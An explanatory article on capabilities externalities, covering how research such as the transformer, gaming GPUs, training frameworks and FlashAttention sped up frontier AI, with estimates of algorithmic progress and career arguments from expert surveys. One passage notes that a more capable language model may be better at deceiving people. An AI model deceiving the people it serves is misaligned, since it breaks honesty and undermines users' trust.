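# Capabilities externalities: how AI research speeds up dangerous development without aiming at it

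## What is a capabilities externality?

A capabilities externality is an advance in the general abilities of AI systems that is a side effect of work with another purpose. The idea matters mainly to people who think advanced AI could be dangerous and who work in the field or are thinking of joining it. If these side effects are large, a person can bring a dangerous technology closer without trying to build it.

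The word "externality" comes from economics. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses it for the effects that a decision to consume, produce or invest has on people who take no direct part in the transaction, when the price doesn't reflect those effects. A polluting factory pays for its materials and labour but not its neighbours' medical bills, so it produces more than it would if it had to pay them. Externalities can also be good, and Helbling's standard example is research. A company that pays for research adds to knowledge that others build on, so it collects only part of the gain.

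Suppose a researcher who wants better machine translation finds a way to train a more accurate translation model on the same chips, and publishes it. Some years later, other people use her method to train models that write software, make plans and answer questions on almost any subject. Her employer and its customers paid for translation and had no part in this later work. On Helbling's account, this spillover is an ordinary positive externality, the kind governments ought to subsidise. It becomes a negative one only if the general models are dangerous and getting them sooner leaves people worse off, which takes a separate argument.

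The AI term also differs from the economic one in that it excludes intended advances. A factory owner who knows the factory pollutes still produces an externality. But a company that trains a stronger general model because it wants one has not produced a capabilities externality, since the advance is the product. The company may still impose risk on outsiders. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this a "hazard externality": each company gains from arriving earlier and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In Gan's model, three competing companies complete the last stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. These figures come from a modeled scenario and are not measurements, and much of the gap comes from the contest for commercial leadership.

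### Some basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They can build stronger models by using more compute or finding better algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and algorithms are the procedures by which a model learns and works. A better algorithm, such as the one the translation researcher found, gets more ability out of the same compute.

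Compute costs money and is limited. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a developer dividing it among serving customers, research that makes models stronger, and research that makes them less likely to cause harm. A chip can do only one of these at a time, while an algorithm can be used for all three at once. This difference matters for how people discuss capabilities externalities.

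### A narrow definition and a broad one

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use "capabilities externalities" specifically for a side effect of safety research. In their example, a researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Model B scores higher than A on safety but no higher on general capabilities. Model C scores higher than A on both, and the externality is the rise in general capabilities from A to C.

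They use "general capabilities" to mean abilities such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making over many steps in typical environments. They specify "typical" because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows, roughly, that no learning method beats the others across every task that can be defined mathematically. A "general" ability is therefore one that helps with the tasks people meet in practice.

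Truthfulness shows how the two scores can be hard to separate. A researcher who wants a more truthful model might improve its accuracy (how often it is right), its calibration (how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right), or its honesty (whether it reports what it internally represents as true). Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that better accuracy clearly advances general capabilities, and they encourage safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

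They do not think capabilities are bad in themselves. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of a more capable language model, which is better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people because it reasons better. The safety score alone therefore cannot show whether model C is safer overall than model A.

The broad definition covers any AI work, not just safety research, that advances general capabilities without aiming at AGI, such as translation, chip design, a popular product or a student's thesis. Arguments about careers need this broader definition because most AI jobs have nothing to do with a safety metric. In *Anonymous advice*, a collection of views from 11 unnamed experts published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Expert 6 explains how such work can speed up AGI. Some of it directly removes a likely obstacle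 to AGI, above all by making it cheaper to train large models with an understanding of the world. Expert 6 calls this "AGI-bottleneck" work. Other work encourages people to invest in AGI-bottleneck research or to spend more on training large models. A translation researcher may do both, since she publishes a method and also advertises what such methods can do.

The broad definition is harder to apply. Hendrycks and Mazeika can compare a model's scores before and after a change, but nobody can run that test on a conference demonstration that persuaded an investor to fund a new laboratory. The definition also covers so much that the size of an effect matters more than whether it qualifies. Expert 6 similarly concludes that calling a project "capabilities" at a glance reveals little about whether it is good or bad.

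### The capabilities commons

The bluntest statement of the worry in 80,000 Hours' collection comes from Expert 5, who sees no existing plan for keeping AGI from destroying the world and thinks it unacceptable, in that situation, to "burn the capabilities commons". The expert lists the acts that do it:

- publishing advances in capabilities
- opening models, or releasing source code
- drawing attention to the techniques behind an advance that a company had kept closed
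- showing off exciting abilities, so that other people enter the field
- making AI companies look so profitable and easy to fund that everyone wants to start one

The last two need not reveal any know-how, so an impressive demonstration with no technical detail would count. The expert describes staying closed as "cooperating" and being open as "defecting."

Ideas are "nonrival", as Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. Any number of people can use the Pythagorean theorem at once without using it up, whereas drawing more irrigation water from a river leaves less for everyone else. This makes knowledge nearly the opposite of a commons as usually described, which is a pasture shared by a whole village. Each herder gains from grazing one more animal, but the damage to the grass falls on everybody, and together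 the herders ruin the pasture.

Suppose output Y depends on a stock of ideas A and on all other inputs X, such as people, machines and buildings, so that Y = F(A, X). Doubling X by building an identical second laboratory doubles output, because the second can follow the same instructions as the first: F(A, 2X) = 2Y. Doubling the ideas as well more than doubles output: F(2A, 2X) > 2Y. A better training method works the same way. Every developer that learns of it can use it in all its data centres, and the inventor still has it. Publication enlarges the stock of ideas and is hard to reverse, whereas a village that overgrazes its pasture can remove some animals and wait for the grass to recover.

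If anything gets used up, it is the time available for safety work. Expert 3 in the 80,000 Hours collection says so and gives an example. Suppose humanity can last five years after the invention of AGI before somebody uses one disastrously, and some safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study but ten years with one. If the work adds up evenly, the five years after AGI cover half the problem, and the other half needs ten years of work beforehand. If AGI arrives after eight years instead of ten, a tenth of the problem is still unsolved when the time runs out. The expert grants that an AGI would make some of the work much easier, but the example assumes that other work has to happen in sequence and cannot be compressed into five years with any amount of help.

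*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes a similar idea. Two firms each choose a speed of development between zero and one, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of institutions, rises at a fixed rate r, also between zero and one. In each period, a leader at full speed moves ahead of the threshold by 1 − r, while a pause lets the threshold catch up by r. If r is a quarter, it takes three periods of pause to offset one period at full speed. In these terms, the common resource is the margin between the leader's capability and the threshold, and a capabilities externality is anything that raises the leader's capability without raising the threshold.

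In practice, much safety research consists of studying the latest models, so its pace depends partly on what developers do. This weakens the picture, though perhaps less than it seems to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work before it is replaced.

Time left to prepare resembles the atmosphere more than a pasture. Helbling describes the atmosphere as a global public good that nobody owns, so the harm from emissions falls on the whole world and little compels emitters to take it into account. The comparison is imperfect because an extra unit of AI research does not shorten the time left by a fixed amount, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it. In Gan's model, when a developer halves the share of compute it gives to capability research, from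 50 to 25 percent, the last stretch of development lengthens only from 18 months to 22.1, because the slower developer reaches each later stage with more chips and makes up part of the delay. Publishing a method that a rival would have found the following month may also shorten the time left very little.

### Differential technological development

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed differential technological development, a policy of holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines and antiviral drugs before biological weapons. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are many independent powers and a ban would not hold everywhere. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies,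 but with a self-replicating machine that could destroy the natural environment, a single breach might be final. He argued that people can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. *Differential progress*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a wider version that covers progress of any kind, including progress outside technology.

Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same reasoning to a single research project. They ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, so that safety improves more than it would have anyway as models improved. On that test, a small capabilities externality can be acceptable if the gain in safety is large. Someone who accepts Expert 3's clock would also want to know whether the project brings the deadline closer for all the other problems that still need years of work,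 which can't be judged from the project's own balance of safety and capabilities.

The principle also does not specify which technologies to promote and which to hold back. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to promote. He accepted that it had its own dangers, but argued that people would have to face them eventually anyway and that an early superintelligence could help with the other risks, for instance by advising on policy.

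### Three claims in the career argument

Helbling reviews two remedies for externalities. One is a tax equal to the harm, which Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, and the other is bargaining between the parties, which Ronald Coase analysed in 1960. Bargaining needs clear property rights, low transaction costs and good information, and all three are missing here. Nobody owns the time before AGI, the people harmed by shortening it include everyone alive, and no one can say how many days sooner a given paper makes AGI arrive. A tax would face the same measurement problem. So the argument is addressed to individuals instead, which is not how economists usually deal with externalities. The argument is that this work speeds up AI and that AI that arrives faster is worse, so a person who cares about the danger should not do the work.

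Someone can accept that the work speeds up AI but deny that faster progress is worse. Bostrom took this view of superintelligence in 2002. In the 80,000 Hours collection, Expert 4 sees considerations of comparable size on both sides. An earlier AGI would leave less time for safety research and governance, which is bad, but it might also mean that fewer organisations are building one during the critical period, which would be good.

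A person may also hold the reverse combination of views, wishing that AI would arrive later but thinking that one more employee makes almost no difference to the date. Expert 8 comes close to this position because companies already pay billions for capabilities work, but also doubts that a somewhat earlier arrival would reduce safety much.

A person can also accept both factual claims and take the job without contradiction. Expert 1 wishes AI companies would slow down, but still advises people early in their careers to pursue a technical role at one if it suits them, because the skills they gain probably do more good than their junior contribution does harm. Expert 10 agrees that speeding up capabilities is bad, other things being equal, but thinks the harm is not hard to outweigh.

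The conclusion doesn't have to depend on the factual claims. Someone might think it wrong to take part in a reckless enterprise whether or not their own work changes the date. Expert 5 seems to make this argument as well as the others, calling burning the commons unacceptable "consequentialistically, deontologically, or as a human being", that is, by its results, by the duties it breaches, and by ordinary decency.

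## How does ordinary machine-learning research speed up frontier AI?

The translation researcher in the earlier example is invented, but something similar happened at Google in 2017. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network design that they tested mainly on translating English into German and French. It has since become the standard design for language models. Other researchers have tried to work out how much of the later progress came from the transformer and how much from the many smaller changes published around it.

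### From translation to language models

Most of the leading translation systems of the time used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each word. Each update depends on the previous one, so the chips can't work on the whole sentence at once. A transformer instead compares every word directly with every other word, an operation known as attention, and makes all the comparisons in parallel.

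The result was better translation at a lower training cost. The larger model scored 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches human ones. That was two points above the best earlier system. Training took 3.5 days on eight chips and used about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure compute. The two strongest earlier systems had needed roughly three and eight times as many.

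Turning the translator into a language model took only a small change. A translation transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation piece by piece, with each piece based partly on what it has already written. If researchers drop the encoder and train the decoder on ordinary text, it learns to predict how the text continues. Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli published a decoder-only version in 2018, and OpenAI used the same idea that year for its first GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer". The company trained it to predict the next word in thousands of books and then adapted it to particular tasks, so the general training did not have to be repeated for each one. GPT-2 followed in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, each trained on more text and with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than the one before.

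By early 2024, frontier training runs used about 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses in its calculations. That is more than 400,000 times the translation model's training compute.

Other published results are adopted in large models through a similar process. Publication lets other groups try an idea, and released code saves them from rebuilding it. Google released the transformer team's software, tensor2tensor, which the team credits with "massively accelerating our research". Other groups then run the method on their own data and find out whether the gain depended on details of the original set-up. If the gain persists, a company with enough chips may use the method in a large model. If that model succeeds, more researchers work on the method and publish their own modifications. Within about three years, people had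 proposed so many changes to the transformer that Narang and colleagues (2021) set out to explain why most of them had not been widely adopted, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can compare advances as different as a new network design and a better learning-rate schedule by measuring how much compute each one saves. If an old method reaches some result with compute C and a new method reaches the same result with C/f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. For example, if the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4, and anyone still using the old method needs four times as much compute to keep up.

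A gain of 4 is large, but developers can also achieve it by spending more on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a trend in which the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a gain of 4 is worth about one year of growth in compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated the total gain from all new methods for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on the same few sets of text. They started from a known formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

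L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, E is the loss that no model can get below, and the other letters are constants. A bigger model or more data lowers the loss. They extended the formula to include time by assuming that better methods make each parameter and each piece of data more effective every year, at a steady exponential rate, and they chose the rate that best fitted the 231 results.

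They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Extended from 2014 to 2023, that trend gives a gain in efficiency of about 22,000-fold. (Later papers usually date this figure to 2012–2023.) Over the same years, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold, so additional compute contributed more than better methods did.

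The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues note that their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000. Their model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls that "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still thinks progress is fast, and guesses that it is about tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold.

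*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that other estimates' apparent agreement with the original one should not be reassuring, because the estimates measure different things. It compares three with halving times between six and eight months. Two measure the cost of training a model, and the third measures the cost of running one.

### Where the gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with experiments. They began with ablations, swapping out one component of a model at a time, retraining it and measuring how much more compute it needed. They tested activation functions, normalization, ways of encoding word order, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. Most of these changes brought less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes since the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before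 2017, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but a model that combined the changes gained only 7.9-fold.

That left nearly all of the 22,000 unexplained, so the team tested whether some methods help more as compute grows. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. For each family, they fitted a curve in which the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

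The small difference in exponents makes the transformer's advantage grow with compute. For an LSTM to match a transformer, its compute has to rise as the 1.39th power of the transformer's (0.093 divided by 0.067), so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. A transformer with 2017-style components had almost the same exponent as a modern one, so the later components seem to give about the same gain at every size.

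The team then extended the curves to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023, and added estimates for changes they hadn't tested. This gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the fair way to divide up the total is by logarithms. The base-10 logarithms of the three parts are 2.55, 0.57 and 0.41, which add up to 3.53.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
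|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| "Chinchilla" rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The Chinchilla rebalancing corrected earlier advice about how to spend compute. In 2020 a team at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer who followed this advice would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that model size and data should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2 in this case, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Both teams were studying how to train large language models well, so this gain hardly counts as a side effect.

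The transformer counts as one, at least on the broad definition, and it accounts for nearly three quarters of the reconstructed gain. But a single paper doesn't deserve all the credit. Vaswani and colleagues took attention from earlier translation systems, where it worked alongside a recurrent network, and they also used residual connections, layer normalization and the Adam optimizer, all from other people's papers. The table gives only the gain from the combination, so we can't use it to divide the credit among the people who supplied the parts.

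These numbers are rough. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves have to be extended over a more than 100,000-fold range of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, with the curve pinned to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the rebalancing made up most of it both times. The LSTM may also look worse than it should, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. The figure for the rebalancing assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, which outsiders can't check for many models.

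The larger total, 22,000, is still about 6.5 times 3,360. If small innovations that the experiments missed explained the whole gap, small innovations would account for about 28% of the larger total instead of 12%, and two changes would still account for most of the gain.

Better data could account for some of the gap, which raises a different doubt about who is responsible. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, a 2023 model trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the later Qwen3, whose developers added large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz-like questions. He thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress consists of such choices about data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) tested this idea by combining public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025.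 At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from better recipes.

All the recipes in that test were already transformers, so the result doesn't contradict the table. But it suggests that since 2019, filtering web pages may have contributed more than redesigning networks, at least for small models and fairly easy benchmarks. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for very large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

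They also think compute-equivalent gain undervalues work on network design. Many important innovations stopped large training runs from breaking down, for example when the adjustments to the network suddenly become enormous. Such a method may save no compute in a small model, yet a large model might never finish training without it. The measure also leaves out software that runs the same calculation faster and everything that happens after pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to about a tenfold gain in pre-training compute.

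### How much does a typical paper contribute?

Direct tests of published modifications are consistent with the decomposition. Narang and colleagues tried more than 40 changes to the transformer under identical conditions and found that many did not help. They suggest that a modification often works only in the setting where it was first tried, or depends on details of its inventors' code.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese technology company Tencent with a newer set of modifications. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion pieces of text, testing 19 modifications or combinations of them one at a time. They also trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to measure how much its score varies by chance. After a correction for testing many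 things at once, two of the 19 raised the average score on 12 benchmarks by more than chance would explain, and five clearly lowered it. The better of the two raised the score from 48.3% to 49.2%. When the other was tried at 3 billion parameters, training broke down in all three attempts.

Zhao and colleagues chose the 19 modifications by hand to cover the main kinds of change, so the result isn't an estimate for all papers. They also used the same training settings for every modification, and some might have done better with settings chosen for them individually. Even so, the modifications did poorly, given that most had been published with claims of improvement. A student who publishes a change like these is unlikely to bring AGI noticeably closer through the change itself.

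This kind of test would not detect cases where a failed modification gives someone else the idea for one that works. More seriously, a comparison at one or three billion parameters could miss the rare changes whose advantage grows with compute, and those changes account for most of the measured gain.

### Can anyone spot the important results early?

If a few papers matter a great deal and most hardly matter, a cautious researcher would want to know in advance whether hers will matter. Gundlach and colleagues think this is hard to predict when gains depend on scale. A method may look ordinary in a small experiment, or even worse than the old one, and outperform it only with far more compute than its inventor can afford.

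The transformer was a partial exception. "Attention Is All You Need" showed in 2017 that it beat the best translation systems with a fraction of the training compute, and also tested it on analysing English grammar to see whether it worked on other tasks. The result was clearly strong, but the experiments could not show how large the advantage would be at much larger scale. According to the reconstruction, the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels, and its lead has grown since then because developers kept buying chips.

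Responsibility for AI progress is hard to divide between the people who invent new methods and the people who buy the chips to run them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, which covered the period up to 2025. They show a 21,400-fold gain with the actual growth in compute, but only a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gain needed both the new methods and the extra chips, so each group can say that little of it would have happened without the other.

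It also means that a rising trend in efficiency doesn't prove that researchers are still finding important methods. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same design. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against plainer transformers. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that each year's papers were making a large difference, even though the design never changed.

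Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, adds that important results get easier to find as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM about 100-fold, which would be hard to overlook. If so, the inventor of such a method makes it available some months or years sooner, but someone else would eventually have found it. How much sooner depends on how many others are looking.

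### Does public research still reach frontier developers?

The transformer was developed when companies published most of their findings. Frontier development has since moved further into industry. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that companies produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, although the foundations of the field came from universities. A company can train a model using only other people's ideas, so this figure doesn't measure who did the underlying research.

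Citations give some idea of whose work other researchers use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI between 2020 and March 2025. Academic authors had 3,578 papers and 78,858 citations, and corporate authors had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations. Companies were still publishing a good deal, and their papers averaged about 78 citations each, compared with about 22 for academic papers. Experts also move between universities and company laboratories and take their knowledge with them, whether or not they have published it.

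The clearest recent examples of reuse come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February 2024 it published Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training a model by trial and error. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. This removes the need for a second network, which many earlier methods used to judge progress. Talisman's *When the Commons Disappears*, an essay in favour of open research, reports that GRPO is now part of a widely used public software library and is used across the industry. DeepSeek also described a form of attention that cut the memory a running model needs for earlier text by 93.3%, in enough detail for other laboratories to copy it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Talisman quotes, says that such detailed reports are "de-risking ideas" for other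 Chinese companies. A competitor that knows an idea has worked in a large model can skip the experiments needed to find that out.

Tencent's test of 19 modifications is more ordinary evidence. A large company searched the public literature, implemented the modifications it found, and paid for the chips to test which ones worked.

It's harder to tell which public research the leading American developers use, because they now disclose so little. OpenAI gave GPT-3's size and described its training data, but in 2023 it withheld GPT-4's size, design, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Talisman finds nothing about parameters, compute or training data in the 2025 document for GPT-5. These companies can still read every public paper, but outsiders can't see which ones they used. They probably use free results that their competitors find useful, but the evidence for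 this is indirect.

Economists have measured spillovers in other parts of AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) studied Chinese patents that apply AI in particular fields of technology. Universities and other research institutions filed 22% of these patents, and companies filed 70%. When research institutions filed more AI patents in a field, companies filed more in the same field over the following years. This is consistent with academic work leading to commercial work, but academics may simply have noticed the same promising fields earlier than companies did. Patents on applications such as AI for textile machines also have little to do with frontier models.

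Companies have their own reasons for giving results away. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) argues that a firm loses less by helping its rivals when a technology has very many uses and the firm can protect its position in the products it builds on that technology. Large technology companies fit this description fairly well, so some may keep releasing models and methods even as others stop.

An advance can also spread without publication. OpenAI didn't publish the design of o1, its first reasoning model, yet Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with it within months and with less training compute. OpenAI had at least shown that such a model was possible.

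The largest developers benefit most from public methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a university can easily afford, all the progress since the LSTM may amount to only about a 20-fold efficiency gain. At the compute used for a notable 2023 model, the gain is in the thousands. If a method's gains grow with scale, the academic who publishes it may see a modest improvement in her own models, while a company with 100,000 times her compute gets a far larger one.

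## How do frameworks and chips built for other uses speed up AI?

The chips that widened the transformer's lead over older designs were developed from graphics cards made for video games, and researchers program them with free software that other people wrote. The engineers who designed the early graphics cards weren't trying to advance AI, so their work is a very clear case of a capabilities externality on the broad definition.

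### From video games to neural networks

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Video games need this because a scene consists of thousands of points in three dimensions. To show the scene from the player's viewpoint, the chip multiplies the coordinates of every point by the same small grid of numbers, called a matrix, and then works out the colour of each pixel. Few of these calculations depend on each other, so the chip can divide them among hundreds of small processors.

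Neural networks also consist mostly of matrix multiplication, because each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of parameters. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications and gives a million results, and a chip can calculate each result independently. The central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, does this badly. Hooker (2020) explains in *The Hardware Lottery* that a CPU can carry out any complicated series of instructions but has to fetch its data through a single channel, which matrix multiplication soon fills.

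At first, scientists who wanted to use graphics cards for other calculations had to write their problem as a drawing task. In 2007 Nvidia, a leading maker of the cards, released CUDA, a system for writing general programs for them. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train neural networks on a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores. For the largest network in their main speed test, which had 45 million parameters, the card processed a million training examples in about 29 minutes, while the machine's dual-core CPU took more than a day. Across all network sizes in the test, the card was 12 to 72 times faster, with the biggest gains for large networks. The team could train a network of 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks. Published networks of that type had fewer than four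 million parameters at the time.

They had to redesign a good deal by hand to achieve this. Moving data onto the graphics card was so slow that the calculation itself took only 0.5% of the time when they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. They therefore kept all the parameters on the card and sent the training examples in large batches.

Three years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network now called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. They split its 60 million parameters across two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards because one card didn't have enough memory, and trained it on 1.2 million photographs for five to six days. The Toronto entry, which averaged the predictions of several such networks, left the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test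 photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years, most computer-vision researchers had switched to neural networks trained on GPUs.

AI would presumably have made the same progress without games, but later. Hooker notes that most of the ingredients were decades old, and that several groups built chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s. Those projects were short-lived because custom chips cost too much to improve and had no consumer market like the one gamers provided for graphics chips.

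Without graphics cards, closing a 70-fold gap would have taken about 12 years if CPUs had kept doubling in speed every two years. That is a rough upper estimate of the delay. The real delay would probably have been much shorter, because researchers could also combine many CPUs. In 2012, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team managed the same task with a few graphics cards. Graphics cards may have mattered most because they made such experiments affordable outside the largest companies.

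### What a framework does

A student today can skip nearly all the work that Raina and colleagues did by hand, because a software framework does it. A framework is a library of ready-made code for building and training neural networks.

A framework's most important feature is automatic differentiation. To train a network, the computer needs the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Suppose a network has a single parameter w and predicts wx when the right answer is y. If the loss is (wx − y)², the gradient is 2x(wx − y), and training moves w a small step in the opposite direction. This gradient is easy to derive by hand with some calculus, but a network with many layers needs a much longer derivation, and a new one every time the researcher changes the design. A framework records each operation as the network makes its prediction, then goes backwards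 through the record and applies the chain rule at every step, so the researcher only has to write the code for the prediction.

Frameworks also come with kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU, such as one that multiplies two matrices. Fast kernels are hard to write and depend on the details of a particular chip. The user just asks for a multiplication, and the framework picks a suitable kernel.

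Training a large model also takes many chips. In the simplest arrangement, each chip has its own copy of the model and works on different examples. The framework averages the chips' gradients before each step so that the copies stay identical. If the model is too large for one chip, a framework can help split it across several, which the Toronto team had to do themselves.

Theano, developed at the University of Montreal from the late 2000s, was an early framework with both automatic differentiation and GPU support. Google released TensorFlow in 2015 to run across many machines. Both originally required users to describe the whole calculation before running any of it, which made mistakes hard to trace. PyTorch, which Facebook introduced in early 2017, runs each line of code immediately, so a researcher can stop halfway, look at the numbers, and change the network's structure from one example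 to the next.

Faster programming matters because most new ideas fail, as Tencent's test of 19 transformer modifications showed. Suppose a student has 1,000 hours and one idea in 20 works. If each idea takes 100 hours to program, she can try ten and will more likely than not have no successes. If a framework cuts that to ten hours, she can try 100 and expect about five successes. These numbers are invented, and the real saving is hard to measure because nobody has run the same research programme with and without a framework. But the saving applies to every user, so an engineer who speeds up PyTorch for hospitals that analyse scans also speeds it up for a company training a frontier model.

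### FlashAttention

Frameworks are convenient partly because they hide the hardware, but hiding it can waste a lot of computing time. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) saved much of this time by controlling when data moves between a chip's memories, which PyTorch and TensorFlow did not let users control closely. The A100, a data-centre GPU of the time, had at least 40 gigabytes of main memory but only about 20 megabytes of fast memory on the chip, which could move data roughly ten times as quickly.

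For a text of 1,024 pieces, attention makes about a million comparisons, each producing a score. In one of the team's tests, each layer made 16 sets of comparisons for 64 texts at once, or about a billion scores. Standard code writes these scores to main memory and reads them back to turn them into weights that add up to one. It then writes out the weights and reads them back for the next step. The chip spends much of its time waiting for these transfers.

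FlashAttention does the same calculation in blocks that fit into the fast memory, and it never writes out the full table of scores. This is harder than it sounds. The step that produces the weights, called softmax, divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials for the whole row, and a block contains only part of a row. So the program keeps two running numbers for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum so far, ℓ, measured relative to m. To combine two blocks, it takes the larger of m₁ and m₂ as the new m and rescales both sums:

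ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) ℓ₂

FlashAttention rescales the partial output in the same way, so the result matches that of the standard method. Training needs the attention weights again to calculate the gradient. FlashAttention recalculates them block by block, which takes less time than fetching them from main memory.

For the attention step in a medium-sized GPT-2 model, the team measured:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
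|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the code it replaced but finished in less than a fifth of the time. Compute-equivalent gain counts only arithmetic, so FlashAttention would look slightly worse by that measure.

Whole training runs sped up less, because attention is only part of a model's computation. GPT-2 trained three times as fast as with standard public code. BERT-large, another language model, trained only 15% faster than the record in an industry speed contest, where engineers had already heavily tuned the code. The BERT texts were also half as long, which left less for FlashAttention to save. Frontier developers employ engineers who do this kind of tuning, so their own speedup was probably closer to 15%. The memory savings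 also made longer texts practical, which lets a model work with a whole codebase or several documents at once.

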